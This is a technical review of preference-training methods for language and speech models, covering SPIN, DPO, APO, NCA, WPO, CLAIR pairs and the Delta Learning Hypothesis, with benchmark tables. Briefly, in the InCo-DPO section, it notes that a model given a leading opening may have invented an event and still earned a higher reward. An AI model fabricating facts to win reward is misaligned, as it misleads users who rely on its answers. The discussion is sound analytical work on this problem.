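A 6.7-billion-parameter model was trained on human comparisons of summaries. People preferred its summaries to the authors' own about 70 per cent of the time, or 65 per cent after a correction for length. Even a model trained only to imitate the authors' summaries won 43 per cent of its comparisons with them. If a round of SPIN started from that imitator, and its samples were as good as the summaries in this test, more than four in ten pairs would have the better summary on the rejected side.

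The people who wrote these reference summaries may have known best what they meant, but they weren't trying to write what the raters wanted. One author's summary of his post about a first date at the beach described him as "terrified" and ended by asking what to bring and what to do. The 6.7-billion-parameter model's summary added that the couple would cycle there, which helps a reader who can't see the post. In another common dataset, made up of news articles, Stiennon and colleagues found that raters preferred an article's first three sentences to its reference summary.

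Human references are sometimes harder to beat. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), human evaluators preferred GPT-3's summaries to human-written ones 19 per cent of the time, and those of its successor, InstructGPT, 35 per cent of the time. The study's best method reached 51 per cent, about level with the human writers, and a larger follow-up, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023), reported a similar 50.8 per cent. Whether a reference belongs on the preferred side therefore depends on who wrote it, for what purpose, and how good the model already is.

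### The shortcut problem

Even if the reference answers are better on average, training a model to prefer them over its own outputs can teach it surface features, such as a favourite phrase or the layout, instead of quality.

Suppose people's summaries are accurate 60 per cent of the time and the model's 50 per cent. Suppose also that the model opens 40 per cent of its summaries with a stock phrase that people use only 1 per cent of the time, and that the phrase has nothing to do with accuracy. The ideal log-ratio score adds up the evidence from both features:

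| Summary | From accuracy | From phrase | Ideal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, no phrase | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Inaccurate, no phrase | −0.22 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Accurate, with phrase | 0.18 | −3.69 | −3.51 |
| Inaccurate, with phrase | −0.22 | −3.69 | −3.91 |

An inaccurate summary without the phrase scores far higher than an accurate one with it. The classifier's scores are correct, because the phrase is better evidence of who wrote the text than accuracy is. If people were accurate less often than the model, accuracy would lower the score.

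Whether this matters depends on what the trainer does with the score. If training reached the ideal end point at β = 1, the model would write like the references in every respect, with 60 per cent accuracy and hardly any stock phrases. A real run may stop when the model has learned mainly the most obvious features of the references, and a small β exaggerates those features. The danger is greatest if the trainer treats the score as a measure of quality and picks the highest-scoring answers.

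DITTO is meant to teach a model most of the surface features that distinguish a person's writing from the model's own. Shaikh and colleagues found that GPT-4's emails were full of stock phrases, such as hoping that a message "finds you well", and that DITTO's emails used them less. A person who never writes that way wants this change. But a model may learn to sound human in general without learning to sound like the particular writer. In translation and summarisation, the same kind of change is an improvement only if readers find the text better.

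### Inverse-RLignment: comparing a model with itself

Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *Inverse-RLignment*, describe this problem as one of heterogeneous data. They start from the difference between two KL divergences. SFT minimises the forward divergence, which tends to make the model cover everything the references contain. The reverse divergence penalises the model for writing what the demonstrator (the person or system behind the references) would rarely write, so the model concentrates on the demonstrator's most typical answers.

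Computing the reverse divergence requires the demonstrator's probability for each answer, which is unknown. As in NCE, a classifier that separates reference answers from the model's own samples can estimate the ratio of that probability to the model's, and its output can serve as a reward. But the demonstrator and the model write differently, so the classifier may reward verb choice or format instead of quality. Sun and van der Schaar expect this problem to get worse after SFT, because the model's answers are then closer to the references in quality and more of the remaining difference comes from who wrote them.

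Their solution removes the reference answers from the comparison. They first run SFT on the references, then train the classifier with samples from the SFT model as the preferred side and samples from the original model as the rejected side. Both sets of samples come from versions of the same model, so many of its habits appear on both sides and cancel, leaving mostly what SFT changed. The classifier then picks the best of several answers from the SFT model, which in effect pushes the output further in the direction SFT had already moved it.

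This only reduces the problem, because SFT also teaches the model the demonstrator's phrases and layout. The classifier can still reward these, since they distinguish the SFT model's answers from the original model's. This approach also depends on SFT having made the model better. If the references are worse than the model's own answers, as some Reddit summaries were, the classifier will favour the worse answers.

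Sun and van der Schaar tested the idea on two sets of prompts, one about harmless answers and one about helpful ones. They used GPT-2 for the first and the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma for the second. According to public reward models, which score answers for quality, their classifier chose better answers than classifiers trained directly on the references, and did about as well as one trained on human preference labels. GPT-4 as judge gave a similar picture:

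| Answers picked by the new classifier, compared with | Harmless: win | lose | Helpful: win | lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a plain answer from the SFT model | 67.7% | 17.6% | 93.2% | 2.9% |
| answers picked by a classifier trained on preference labels | 42.2% | 22.7% | 31.8% | 38.3% |

These results support the new pairs, but GPT-4 both wrote the reference answers and judged the outcome. The experiments therefore included no human references, whose surface features should differ most from a model's. They also compared only the results of using each classifier and did not examine which features it had learned to reward.

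Another result in the same paper suggests that a direct contrast can work despite the shortcut. Sun and van der Schaar also ran DPO with GPT-4's answers as the preferred side and the original model's samples as the rejected side, which amounts to one round of SPIN without prior SFT. On both tasks, this did better than DPO trained on the human preference data. GPT-4's answers were probably better than the small models' in most pairs, so preferring them usually meant preferring the better answer, even if the model also learned other differences between the two sides.

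## Revised and stronger-model answers as the preferred side

An independently written reference answer differs from the model's own sample in many ways unrelated to quality. To reduce these differences, a person or a stronger model corrects the model's own answer, and the model is then trained to prefer the corrected version to the original. Since the two texts share much of their wording, the preference label depends mostly on the corrections.

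The overlap also affects the DPO loss. Each answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, and the two answers are identical up to the first correction, so the tokens before it add the same amount to both scores and cancel. Shared words after the correction follow slightly different text, but the gradients that raise and lower their probabilities still largely cancel.

### How CLAIR revises an answer

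D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, call their version CLAIR (Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions). The model in training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, answers a prompt. GPT-4 Turbo, acting as a teacher improving a student's work, then revises the answer minimally. It is instructed to make the answer clearer, more correct and more engaging, and to copy everything that needs no correction. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues discarded revisions that changed the length too much or broke the required format, which left about 29,000 pairs from 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts.

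In one example, the prompt contains a table of five restaurants, three of them in Paris. Llama's answer gives the number in Paris first as two, then as three. GPT-4 Turbo corrected the first count, but it also rewrote most of the surrounding sentences and added a remark about Paris as a culinary capital. Revisions often changed far more than necessary. On average, an answer and its revision shared 43 per cent of their combined vocabulary, compared with 39 per cent for two separate answers by Llama and 24 per cent for an answer by Llama and an independent one by GPT-4 Turbo.

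### APO-zero and APO-down

The same paper introduces Anchored Preference Optimization (APO), a family of losses that, like NCA, control the chosen and the rejected answer separately. With r = β · s, and w and l marking the chosen and the rejected answer, the two main versions are

APO-zero: −σ(r_w) + σ(r_l)

APO-down: σ(r_w) − σ(r_w − r_l).

APO-zero raises the chosen answer's probability and lowers the rejected answer's. It weights each change by σ(r)(1 − σ(r)), where r is that answer's score. This weight is 0.25 at the start of training and shrinks as the score moves away from zero in either direction. APO-zero is therefore weak at repairing likelihood displacement. If the chosen answer's score, r_w, has fallen to −2, APO-zero raises that answer's probability with a weight of about 0.1, compared with 0.82 for NCA.

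APO-down lowers the probability of both answers, but lowers the rejected answer's more. At the first step, the upward and downward pushes on the chosen answer cancel, so only the rejected answer loses probability. Once a gap has opened between the two answers, the downward push on the chosen answer is stronger than the upward one. With r_w at 0 and r_l at −2, for example, the net downward weight is 0.145 on the chosen answer and 0.105 on the rejected one.

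D'Oosterlinck and colleagues recommend APO-zero when the chosen answers are better than what the model already writes, and APO-down when they are worse. Suppose the chosen answers deserve 8 out of 10, the rejected ones 6, and the model's usual answers 9. The preference is correct, but making the chosen answers more likely would make the model worse. By this rule, APO-zero suits reference answers from an expert or a stronger model. Researchers have also tried it on expert speech.

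Without the logarithm, neither loss is a form of NCE, so neither estimates the distribution of the reference answers. In the three-answer example, APO-zero's expected loss is lowest when the model always gives answer A, whatever the value of β. As with the linear version of SPIN, only the fading weights and the end of training limit how far the model moves toward that result.

### Four kinds of pair compared

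D'Oosterlinck and colleagues built four datasets from the same prompts. The first contains the CLAIR pairs. The second pairs two of Llama's own samples, with GPT-4 Turbo judging which is better. The third contains existing judged pairs from UltraFeedback, written by other models. In the fourth, GPT-4 Turbo answers each prompt independently, and its answer is preferred to Llama's sample, as in a round of SPIN with references written by GPT-4 Turbo.

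They trained Llama for 18 passes over each dataset with β = 0.1 and tested it after every pass on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. Before training, Llama scored 41.45 per cent on the June 2024 version of the test and 40.5 per cent on the August version. The table shows the gain in points at the best of the 18 checkpoints, with June first and August second.

| Preferred over rejected | SFT on preferred side | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
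|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revision over own sample (CLAIR) | 0.65 / 2.70 | 0.55 / 5.05 | 7.65 / 5.95 | −1.05 / −1.20 |
| Better over worse own sample | 0.65 / 4.20 | 4.00 / 5.20 | 4.65 / 5.35 | 3.65 / 4.25 |
| Better over worse answer by other models | −1.95 / 2.85 | 1.10 / 4.30 | 0.80 / 4.65 | 2.70 / 4.80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo's independent answer over own sample | 2.45 / 5.05 | −5.00 / −3.10 | −1.70 / −4.85 | −6.50 / 1.65 |

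The last row is the most relevant to SPIN. Imitating GPT-4 Turbo's independent answers helped, but contrasting them with the model's own samples mostly made the model worse, even at its best checkpoint. Sun and van der Schaar had succeeded with a similar contrast, but on much weaker models. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had already gone through extensive fine-tuning, so style probably made up more of the remaining difference between its answers and GPT-4 Turbo's.

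Training on the contrast between revised answers and the model's own worked better than imitating the revised answers. On the August version, SFT on the revised answers gained 2.70 points, DPO 5.05 and APO-zero 5.95. The June comparison with SFT is less reliable because the first two rows have identical SFT figures, including averages and standard deviations, and one set is probably a copying error.

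CLAIR's lead over other preference pairs is smaller than its headline gain of 7.65 points suggests. Picking the best of 18 checkpoints by test score inflates every figure, and with 988 questions a single score has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Averaged over all checkpoints, CLAIR with APO-zero beat the best result for pairs of the model's own samples ranked by a judge by 1.3 points on both versions of the benchmark. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges the answers, the judge-ranked pairs did better, gaining 7.6 points to CLAIR's 5.1.

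More than half of CLAIR's June gain came from trivia questions, where accuracy rose from 34 to 49 per cent, while accuracy on MMLU questions fell from 44 to 39 per cent. Revised answers to unrelated prompts are unlikely to have taught the model that many facts. The model's answers also became about 500 characters longer, which may have given it more chances to mention the correct answer.

The APO rule held in its clearest test, the CLAIR pairs, where APO-zero did far better than APO-down. In the third row, where models weaker than Llama wrote about 80 per cent of the preferred answers, APO-down came first, but by only 0.15 points on the August version. The rule failed on GPT-4 Turbo's independent answers, where APO-zero did harm even though the answers were better than Llama's. Knowing that the preferred answer is better is evidently not enough if the two answers also differ in many irrelevant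 ways.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues also tracked probabilities on 100 held-out pairs. The curves for revisions and for GPT-4 Turbo's independent answers looked very similar, although training on the revisions helped and training on the independent answers did harm. Such curves are therefore a poor guide to whether training is working. Even after training on CLAIR pairs, Llama's original answers remained more probable than the revisions. T-SPIN was designed to remove this mismatch, but training on CLAIR pairs produced the largest gain in the experiment despite it.

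### From human edits to pairs of models

People can also revise answers. For Llama 3, Meta ranked an answer edited by an annotator above the chosen answer, which ranked above the rejected one. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues note that this process seemed intended to widen the difference in quality rather than to keep the two texts similar.

Developers of open models have since turned to cheaper pairs, in which a larger model writes the preferred answer and a smaller one the rejected answer. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) introduced an open model with three billion parameters. According to BestHub's *Smol Training Playbook*, a digest of the company's training guide, its preference data ranked answers from a strong model such as Qwen3-32B above those from a weak one such as Qwen3-0.6B. The digest adds that SmolLM3 used APO, with APO-zero for preferred answers far better than the model's own.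 Neither answer comes from the model in training, so developers can generate the data once and use it for any model.

The developers of Olmo 3, another open model, first tried to improve on its predecessor's preference data by using better models to write the answers. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that this brought no gain until they deliberately lowered the quality of the rejected answers. They then combined pairs judged by GPT with pairs built from a stronger and a weaker model, because each type improved different benchmarks. They also limited the difference in length between the two answers in a pair. Later reinforcement learning progressed more reliably when it started from the resulting model.

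### The Delta Learning Hypothesis

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) make the case for these pairs in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They propose that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two answers even if neither is better than what the model already writes. Imitating the better answer would then be useless or harmful, but learning to prefer it to the worse one would still show the model how to improve.

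A small experiment tested this idea with bold section headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct used 5.9 headings per answer on average. SFT on answers with three headings reduced this to 4.4. DPO that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, with nearly every word becoming a heading. Reversing the preference reduced the average to 1.1, and training on pairs with equal numbers of headings barely changed it. These results support the hypothesis, but they also show that DPO can greatly exaggerate a difference in style.

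The main experiment started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model that had completed SFT. Its developers' preference data contained answers from models with up to 72 billion parameters, which GPT-4o judged at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but generated the answers with two small models from the same family, and always treated the larger model's answer as the preferred one. The average score covers 11 benchmarks.

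| Preference data | Preferred model: average | GSM8K | After DPO: average | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | – | 57.2 | 76.0 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 66.2 | 59.3 | 79.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 75.7 | 61.1 | 81.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 77.7 | 63.4 | 83.4 |
| Tülu 3's own pairs | – | – | 63.0 | 84.2 |

The best pair of small models matched the expensive data. However, its preferred model, Qwen 2.5 3B, scored 63.1 on the MATH benchmark against the starting model's 31.2, so the starting model could learn from better answers there. The Qwen 1.5B result on GSM8K is clearer evidence that a weaker model's answers can help, because they raised the starting model's score by nearly four points even though Qwen 1.5B scored ten points lower.

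The comparison with imitation is harder to interpret. In slides titled *Research in the Wild*, Geng and Lambert (2026) contrast the GSM8K score of 81.5 with a score of 46.4 after SFT on the same weak data. But the Llama model that wrote the answers in that data scores 75.7, and a student that copied it faithfully should do about as well. The SFT student scored almost 30 points lower, which suggests that the training damaged it in some other way, perhaps by changing how it laid out its solutions.

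Geng and colleagues then tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, with GPT-4o rating the answers from 1 to 5. Results improved as the gap between the two models' average ratings grew, up to about 0.55, and then levelled off. Better preferred answers also helped until they matched the student's own level, but further improvement added little. Two pairings, 72B over 32B and 72B over 14B, made the student worse. In those runs, the student became less likely to produce either answer. Geng and colleagues suspect that it was unlearning good behaviour, since even the rejected answers were much better than its own.

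They also reversed SPIN's arrangement by putting the model's own samples on the preferred side. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained to prefer its own answers to those of a 3B Llama model, and its average on eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. SFT on its own answers lowered the average to 62.7, and training it to prefer the 3B model's answers lowered it to 63.2. The gain is small, but the drop when the preference was reversed suggests that its direction mattered.

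Their theoretical explanation uses logistic regression, a simple classifier. Two teachers label the data, and training moves the student's parameters along the difference between the teachers' parameter vectors. If the stronger teacher is closer to the true parameters, this difference points partly towards them, however weak both teachers are. The rest is noise from the teachers' mistakes. With thousands of parameters and teachers drawn at random, that noise is almost unrelated to the student's mistakes, so a moderate amount of training usually helps. Real models, however, are not drawn at random, and some of their differences recur throughout a dataset.

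### Does the gap matter more than quality?

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They found that changing the quality of the rejected answers made little difference, while improving the chosen answers consistently helped, even when the quality gap between the two stayed the same. They also show that DPO essentially reduces to SFT on the chosen answers if those stay fixed and the rejected ones always come from the current model. This agrees with the earlier result on samples drawn fresh from the model being trained.

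In one theorem, they prove that an answer missing from the preference data cannot gain probability, which would make it hard for a model to surpass its data. The theorem does not hold for a real language model. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, "Yes" gained probability even though it was not in the training pair. The results in *Olmo 3* also contradict the claim that rejected answers matter little. The two findings may apply to different ranges, because Geng and colleagues also found that raising the quality of the chosen answers helps when the student is still better than those answers.

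In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the hypothesis on reasoning. They trained Nemotron-8B to prefer solutions from a 7B model to those from a 3B model, without checking any answers. Nemotron-8B did about as well as when it was trained on pairs from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, with the preferred solution chosen by whether its final answer was correct. When they replaced the 7B model with stronger ones, mathematics scores hardly changed, but results on science and code improved steadily.

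Another experiment by Lee and colleagues fits the hypothesis less well. They paired solutions from a single model in all four combinations of right and wrong answers. Every combination raised the mathematics score from about 71.1 per cent to between 71.9 and 73.0 per cent, even the one that preferred wrong answers to right ones. They conclude that the quality of the reasoning matters more than the final answer. But since preferring right answers and preferring wrong ones both raised the score, part of the gain may come from DPO training in general, or from chance.

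A wider gap between models can also fail to help. ZeroSearch models are trained to answer questions by searching. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-8B to prefer the 7B ZeroSearch model's answers over the 3B model's lowered its score by 1.3 points on MuSiQue, a test of questions that need several facts. Checking the final answers could rank only 18 to 24 per cent of the pairs, mostly because both answers were wrong. The remaining pairs were labelled by model size alone.

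### When the label reveals the author

The most direct challenge comes from Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*. Pairs from two fixed models have the same shortcut problem as human references, since each author's habits predict the label. Suppose a feature appears in a share p_c of the preferred answers and p_r of the rejected ones. If the models write independently, a classifier that sees only this feature picks the preferred answer with accuracy

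½ + ½ |p_c − p_r|.

In the earlier example, the stock phrase appears in 1 per cent of the human summaries and 40 per cent of the machine summaries, so it can be used to tell them apart with 69.5 per cent accuracy. Factual correctness gives only 55 per cent accuracy, because 60 per cent of the human summaries and 50 per cent of the machine summaries are correct. More data from the same two sources does not change these figures.

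Curci and colleagues regenerated the preference data for OLMo2-1B-SFT with several pairs of models. The original data, which used answers from many models and a language model as judge, had raised the model's average score on four benchmarks by 4.80 points. Data from a single pair lowered it by 0.14 points on average. Qwen3-4B's preferred answers were longer than Qwen3-0.6B's rejected ones in 82 per cent of cases, compared with 55 per cent in the original data. Preferred and rejected answers from two pairs of OLMo models differed little in length. But in one of the two datasets that Curci and colleagues tested for formatting, layout marks alone perfectly distinguished preferred from rejected answers to school mathematics problems.

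During training, the models learned to tell the sides of single-pair data apart much more accurately, but their benchmark results did not improve to match. This fits the explanation that they learned the authors' habits, but Curci and colleagues did not test this by removing those habits and training again. The original data also had different authors and a judge, so style may not account for the whole difference.

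Curci and colleagues' result is hard to reconcile with another test by Geng and colleagues, who trained the larger OLMo-2-7B-SFT on answers from Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B. The model gained about six points on average on versions of the same four benchmarks, and did about as well as when trained on the OLMo 2 preference data. The choice of benchmarks therefore doesn't explain the disagreement. It might come from the size of the student or from which models wrote the answers, since Curci and colleagues did not test the Qwen 2.5 pair.

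They tested whether answers from more models would help. They drew answers from nine models, ranked them by benchmark scores instead of using a judge, and trained four student models. Three improved more than with single pairs. Gemma2-2B's average gain, for instance, rose from 0.82 to 2.00 points. Mistral-7B did not benefit, and all four did much worse than with judged data.

More authors help because the same model can write the preferred answer in one pair and the rejected answer in another, so its habits stop predicting the label. When the model's own sample is always on the rejected side, its habits still identify the rejected answer, however many writers supply the reference answers. Using a revision of that sample as the preferred answer reduces the problem, because the revision keeps most of the model's habits and only the reviser's additions distinguish it.

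## Expert speech: four losses compared on the same pairs

Most comparisons of losses on pairs of reference answers and a model's own samples come from teams testing their own loss. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (Vu, Zhao and Wang, 2026) compares four losses that others designed, using the same expert answers for each. The models read a text aloud, and the expert answers are either recordings of people or the output of a stronger speech system.

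### Speech as a series of tokens

A speech model can work like a language model once an audio codec has converted sound into tokens. The codec divides a recording into short frames and represents each frame with one or more tokens from a fixed list. *Preference Alignment Improves Language Model-Based TTS* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a codec that produces 50 frames per second, with eight tokens per frame. The model receives the text and a few seconds of the target speaker's voice, then predicts the tokens of the new utterance one after another. A decoder turns these tokens into sound.

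An utterance therefore has a probability and a log-ratio score, as a written answer does, so the same losses apply. The main measure of success is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words in a transcript of the generated speech, divided by the number of words in the text. A speech recogniser produces the transcript.

### Recordings as the preferred side

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *SpeechAlign*, applied SPIN's method to speech. They took 50,000 recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings, and trained a model with DPO to prefer the tokens of each recording to the tokens it generated for the same text. From the second round on, they mixed the model's own samples from the latest two rounds, as in the SPIN experiment. The table shows word error rates on LibriSpeech and on VCTK, whose speakers did not appear in the training data.

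| Model | LibriSpeech | VCTK |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model (SFT) | 7.2 | 8.8 |
| More SFT on the same recordings | 8.0 | 9.8 |
| DPO, round 1 | 6.7 | 8.5 |
| DPO, round 2 | 6.2 | 8.0 |
| DPO, round 3 | 6.0 | 7.9 |

The SFT run used the same recordings and matching training settings, which makes it a better control than the one in the SPIN paper. Contrasting the recordings with the model's own outputs helped here, but more SFT did not. Human raters agreed, scoring naturalness at 3.20 out of 5 before training, 3.07 after more SFT and 3.73 after three rounds of DPO.

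A fourth round made the model worse. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its samples had become too similar to the recordings. The model also had little room left to improve. The original recordings had an error rate of 3.4 per cent, but the rate rose to 5.9 per cent when Zhang and colleagues kept only the tokens that this model predicts and regenerated the rest of the sound. After three rounds, the model's error rate was 6.0 per cent.

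Tian and colleagues had much less success with recordings. They started from a 1.15-billion-parameter model trained on 55,000 hours of speech and compared two kinds of pair. In the first, the preferred side was a recording and the other was a random sample from the model. In the second, both sides were samples from the model, ranked by how closely the voice matched the target speaker. The ranked pairs gave better intelligibility, voice similarity and predicted listener ratings at β = 1, 0.1 and 0.01.

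When recordings were the preferred responses, the model scored the recording above its own sample in 99.9 per cent of pairs after 20 updates. Tian and colleagues conclude that real and generated speech differ in a trivial way once both are converted to tokens, so the model can lower the loss without generating better speech. This is another example of the shortcut problem, based here on a difference that no listener would notice.

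Their best model, trained on its own samples ranked by all three measures, lowered the average error rate from 4.5 to 3.0 per cent. SFT on the preferred samples helped only marginally, so contrast again did more than imitation, though here both samples in each pair came from the model. In *Koel-TTS*, Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2025) likewise argue that real speech differs too much from model-generated tokens to work well with DPO. According to Vu and colleagues, the Koel-TTS model degenerated when real speech was used as the preferred sample under its default DPO settings.

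The value of β probably doesn't explain why SpeechAlign succeeded where these studies failed. SpeechAlign's printed loss has no β, which is equivalent to β = 1, and Tian and colleagues tried that value too. A more likely reason is the strength of the starting model. Tian and colleagues' model already matched the target voice slightly better than the recordings did (0.635 against 0.625), so it had less to learn from them.

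### Two students and two experts

Vu and colleagues trained two student models, CosyVoice, with 300 million parameters, and GPT-SoVITS. The expert speech came from either LibriTTS audiobook recordings or Qwen3-TTS, a speech system with 1.7 billion parameters. Each setting used around 35,000 utterances, or 57 to 58 hours of speech. Training changed only the part of the student that predicts tokens.

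Before training, Vu and colleagues checked how much of the experts' quality remained after their speech was encoded into CosyVoice's tokens and decoded again. The real recordings lost most of their advantage over CosyVoice, but Qwen3-TTS kept its advantage. Its error rate rose from 2.7 to 2.9 per cent, compared with 4.2 per cent for CosyVoice.

Re-encoding raised the recordings' scores on the other two measures. Voice similarity rose from 0.672 to 0.721 (CosyVoice had 0.709), and quality as predicted by the neural network NISQA rose from 4.066 to 4.349 (CosyVoice had 4.357). The re-encoded recordings were therefore about as good as the student's speech on every measure. Training the student to prefer them to its own samples mainly teaches it which tokens come from real recordings, while training it to prefer Qwen3-TTS's speech also teaches it to speak more clearly.

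NISQA scored the original human recordings lower than CosyVoice's output, so it may reward clean sound more than lifelike delivery. A student that learned natural rhythm from the recordings, along with their noise, could score lower as a result.

### Four losses at two values of β

The four losses are DPO, NCA, APO-zero and Weighted Preference Optimization (WPO), which multiplies the DPO loss of each pair by a weight. In its simplest form the weight is

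q(chosen) · q(rejected), with q(y) = p(y)^(1/length of y),

so q is the typical probability of one token under the current model. Pairs that the model might have produced itself count for more. Training treats the weight as a constant, so that the model cannot lower the loss just by making both answers unlikely. The original method also calibrates the weight. It divides each token's probability by the average probability of a token sampled from the model at that point, which brings own samples close to 1.

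Vu and colleagues trained CosyVoice on the real recordings with each loss at β = 0.1 and β = 0.01. They tested it on LibriTTS and SEED, a second set of English texts. The last two columns give the average change in log-probability per token for recordings and for samples from the untrained student.

| Loss | β | Word errors, LibriTTS (%) | Word errors, SEED (%) | Recordings | Student's samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
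| Untrained | – | 3.87 | 4.27 | 0 | 0 |
| DPO | 0.1 | 4.59 | 6.33 | −0.348 | −1.448 |
| DPO | 0.01 | 29.78 | 63.02 | −3.473 | −22.301 |
| WPO | 0.1 | 4.81 | 6.58 | −0.295 | −1.191 |
| WPO | 0.01 | 25.57 | 49.08 | −3.467 | −8.446 |
| APO-zero | 0.1 | 3.73 | 3.70 | +0.083 | −0.516 |
| APO-zero | 0.01 | 3.77 | 3.77 | +0.056 | −9.243 |
| NCA | 0.1 | 3.76 | 3.74 | +0.033 | −0.420 |
| NCA | 0.01 | 3.67 | 3.39 | +0.061 | −7.078 |

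DPO and WPO made the student worse at β = 0.1 and ruined it at β = 0.01. With APO-zero and NCA, changing β made little difference, and the student did slightly better on both tests than it had before training. No recording in the sample gained probability with DPO or WPO, which is an unusually clear case of likelihood displacement. APO-zero and NCA, the two losses that score each answer separately, avoided it. At β = 0.1, 99.8 per cent of recordings gained probability with APO-zero and 96 per cent with NCA.

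The collapse at β = 0.01 probably happens because DPO keeps training on each pair for much longer, until the margin is ten times larger. The gradient also contains β as a factor, but the optimiser, Adam, scales its steps to the typical size of the gradient, which largely cancels a constant factor. The margin per token grew from 1.1 to 18.8. By then the average token of a recording was 32 times less likely, and much of the probability must have gone to sounds on neither side of the pairs.

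Long training made this worse. With two utterances per step and two passes over the data, each run took about 36,000 steps. Tian and colleagues stopped after about 300 steps, with much larger batches and a lower learning rate, and found that β = 0.01 worked best when they trained on ranked samples from their own model. DPO at a small β may therefore need early stopping more than replacement, although DPO at β = 0.1 also lost to the untrained student.

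NCA's finite target seems to have worked as designed. At β = 0.1, the loss stops raising a chosen answer's log-probability once it has risen by 6.9. For an utterance of 200 to 300 tokens, that is a rise of 0.023 to 0.035 per token, and the log-probability of the recordings rose by 0.033 per token. At β = 0.01, the target is ten times as large, and training ended well before reaching it.

The drops in the likelihood of the student's own samples are harder to interpret. NCA at β = 0.01 made the average token of these samples more than a thousand times less likely, yet the student spoke as clearly as before. Either it switched to other tokens that sound just as good, or a few tokens account for most of the drop, as Im and colleagues found with text. Evidently, a loss can make the student's own samples much less likely without harm, as long as something else keeps the expert's speech likely.

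These runs cover one student, one expert and two values of β. The improvements over the untrained student on LibriTTS are only 0.1 to 0.2 points and have no error estimates, so they could be due to chance. But chance could not explain why DPO collapsed while APO-zero and NCA gave stable results.

### Bridge targets

If expert speech is too unlike the student's, one remedy is to have the expert start each answer and the student finish it. *InCo-DPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced this idea for text. A strong model, usually Qwen2.5-72B, writes the first few tokens of an answer, and the model in training writes the rest. It does this five times per prompt, and a reward model picks the best and worst answers as the preference pair.

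The ideal opening was 2 to 10 tokens long. In one example, a prompt asked for a specific event and the model declined to answer. When its answer started with "A few years ago", the model described an event in detail and earned a higher reward, though it may well have invented the event. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after DPO.

| Answers in the pairs | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
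|---|---|---|
| Both from the strong model | 46.9 | 65.8 |
| Both from the model in training | 48.1 | 68.4 |
| Short opening from the strong model, then own continuation | 50.6 | 71.9 |

WPO was less dependable. On a mixture of the model's own samples and the strong model's answers, it raised Gemma-2 to 72.3 but left Llama-3 at 36.1, twelve points below plain DPO on Llama-3's own samples. Wang and colleagues suspect that Llama-3 lost earlier abilities.

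Vu and colleagues adapted the idea to speech and call the mixed utterances Bridge targets. Unlike InCo-DPO, their version has no reward model to check the result, and the expert supplies 40 to 80 per cent of the tokens instead of a handful. The Bridge target is always preferred over the student's own sample, so the expert's habits still reveal which answer is preferred. In InCo-DPO, both answers begin with the strong model's words, so those words can't be used to tell the answers apart.

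The Bridge procedure has two phases. In the first pass over the data, the student learns to prefer Bridge targets to its original samples. It then generates new samples and learns to prefer complete expert utterances to those. Direct training instead makes two passes over complete expert utterances and the original samples. The frozen model is the untrained student throughout. Since the second phase changes both the targets and the samples, comparing the two procedures doesn't show which change caused a difference in their results.

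### Results for CosyVoice

The first table compares the procedures for CosyVoice at β = 0.1. The last two columns give the change in the per-token log-probability of complete expert utterances.

| Expert and loss | LibriTTS errors: Direct | Bridge | SEED errors: Direct | Bridge | Expert speech: Direct | Bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3.87 | – | 4.27 | – | 0 | – |
| Recordings, DPO | 4.59 | 4.26 | 6.33 | 5.77 | −0.348 | −0.225 |
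| Recordings, WPO | 4.81 | 4.18 | 6.58 | 4.87 | −0.295 | −0.101 |
| Recordings, APO-zero | 3.73 | 3.80 | 3.70 | 3.72 | +0.083 | +0.049 |
| Recordings, NCA | 3.76 | 3.78 | 3.74 | 3.97 | +0.033 | +0.022 |
| Qwen3-TTS, DPO | 3.27 | 4.27 | 2.60 | 3.48 | −0.318 | −0.164 |
| Qwen3-TTS, WPO | 3.22 | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.79 | −0.270 | −0.127 |
| Qwen3-TTS, APO-zero | 3.32 | 3.38 | 2.65 | 2.55 | +0.152 | +0.150 |
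| Qwen3-TTS, NCA | 3.62 | 3.48 | 3.24 | 3.38 | +0.038 | +0.039 |

With recordings, Bridge training reduced the harm done by DPO and WPO, but students trained with either loss still did worse than the untrained student. It made little difference with APO-zero and NCA, which had not made the student worse without it.

With Qwen3-TTS as the expert, direct training improved the student with all four losses, and DPO did as well as any. The choice of loss mattered much less when the expert really was easier to understand. On the SEED texts, DPO cut errors from 4.27 to 2.60 per cent, while NCA cut them only to 3.24. NCA helped less because it changed the student's predictions on expert speech only about a twentieth as much as DPO did, measured by KL divergence per token.

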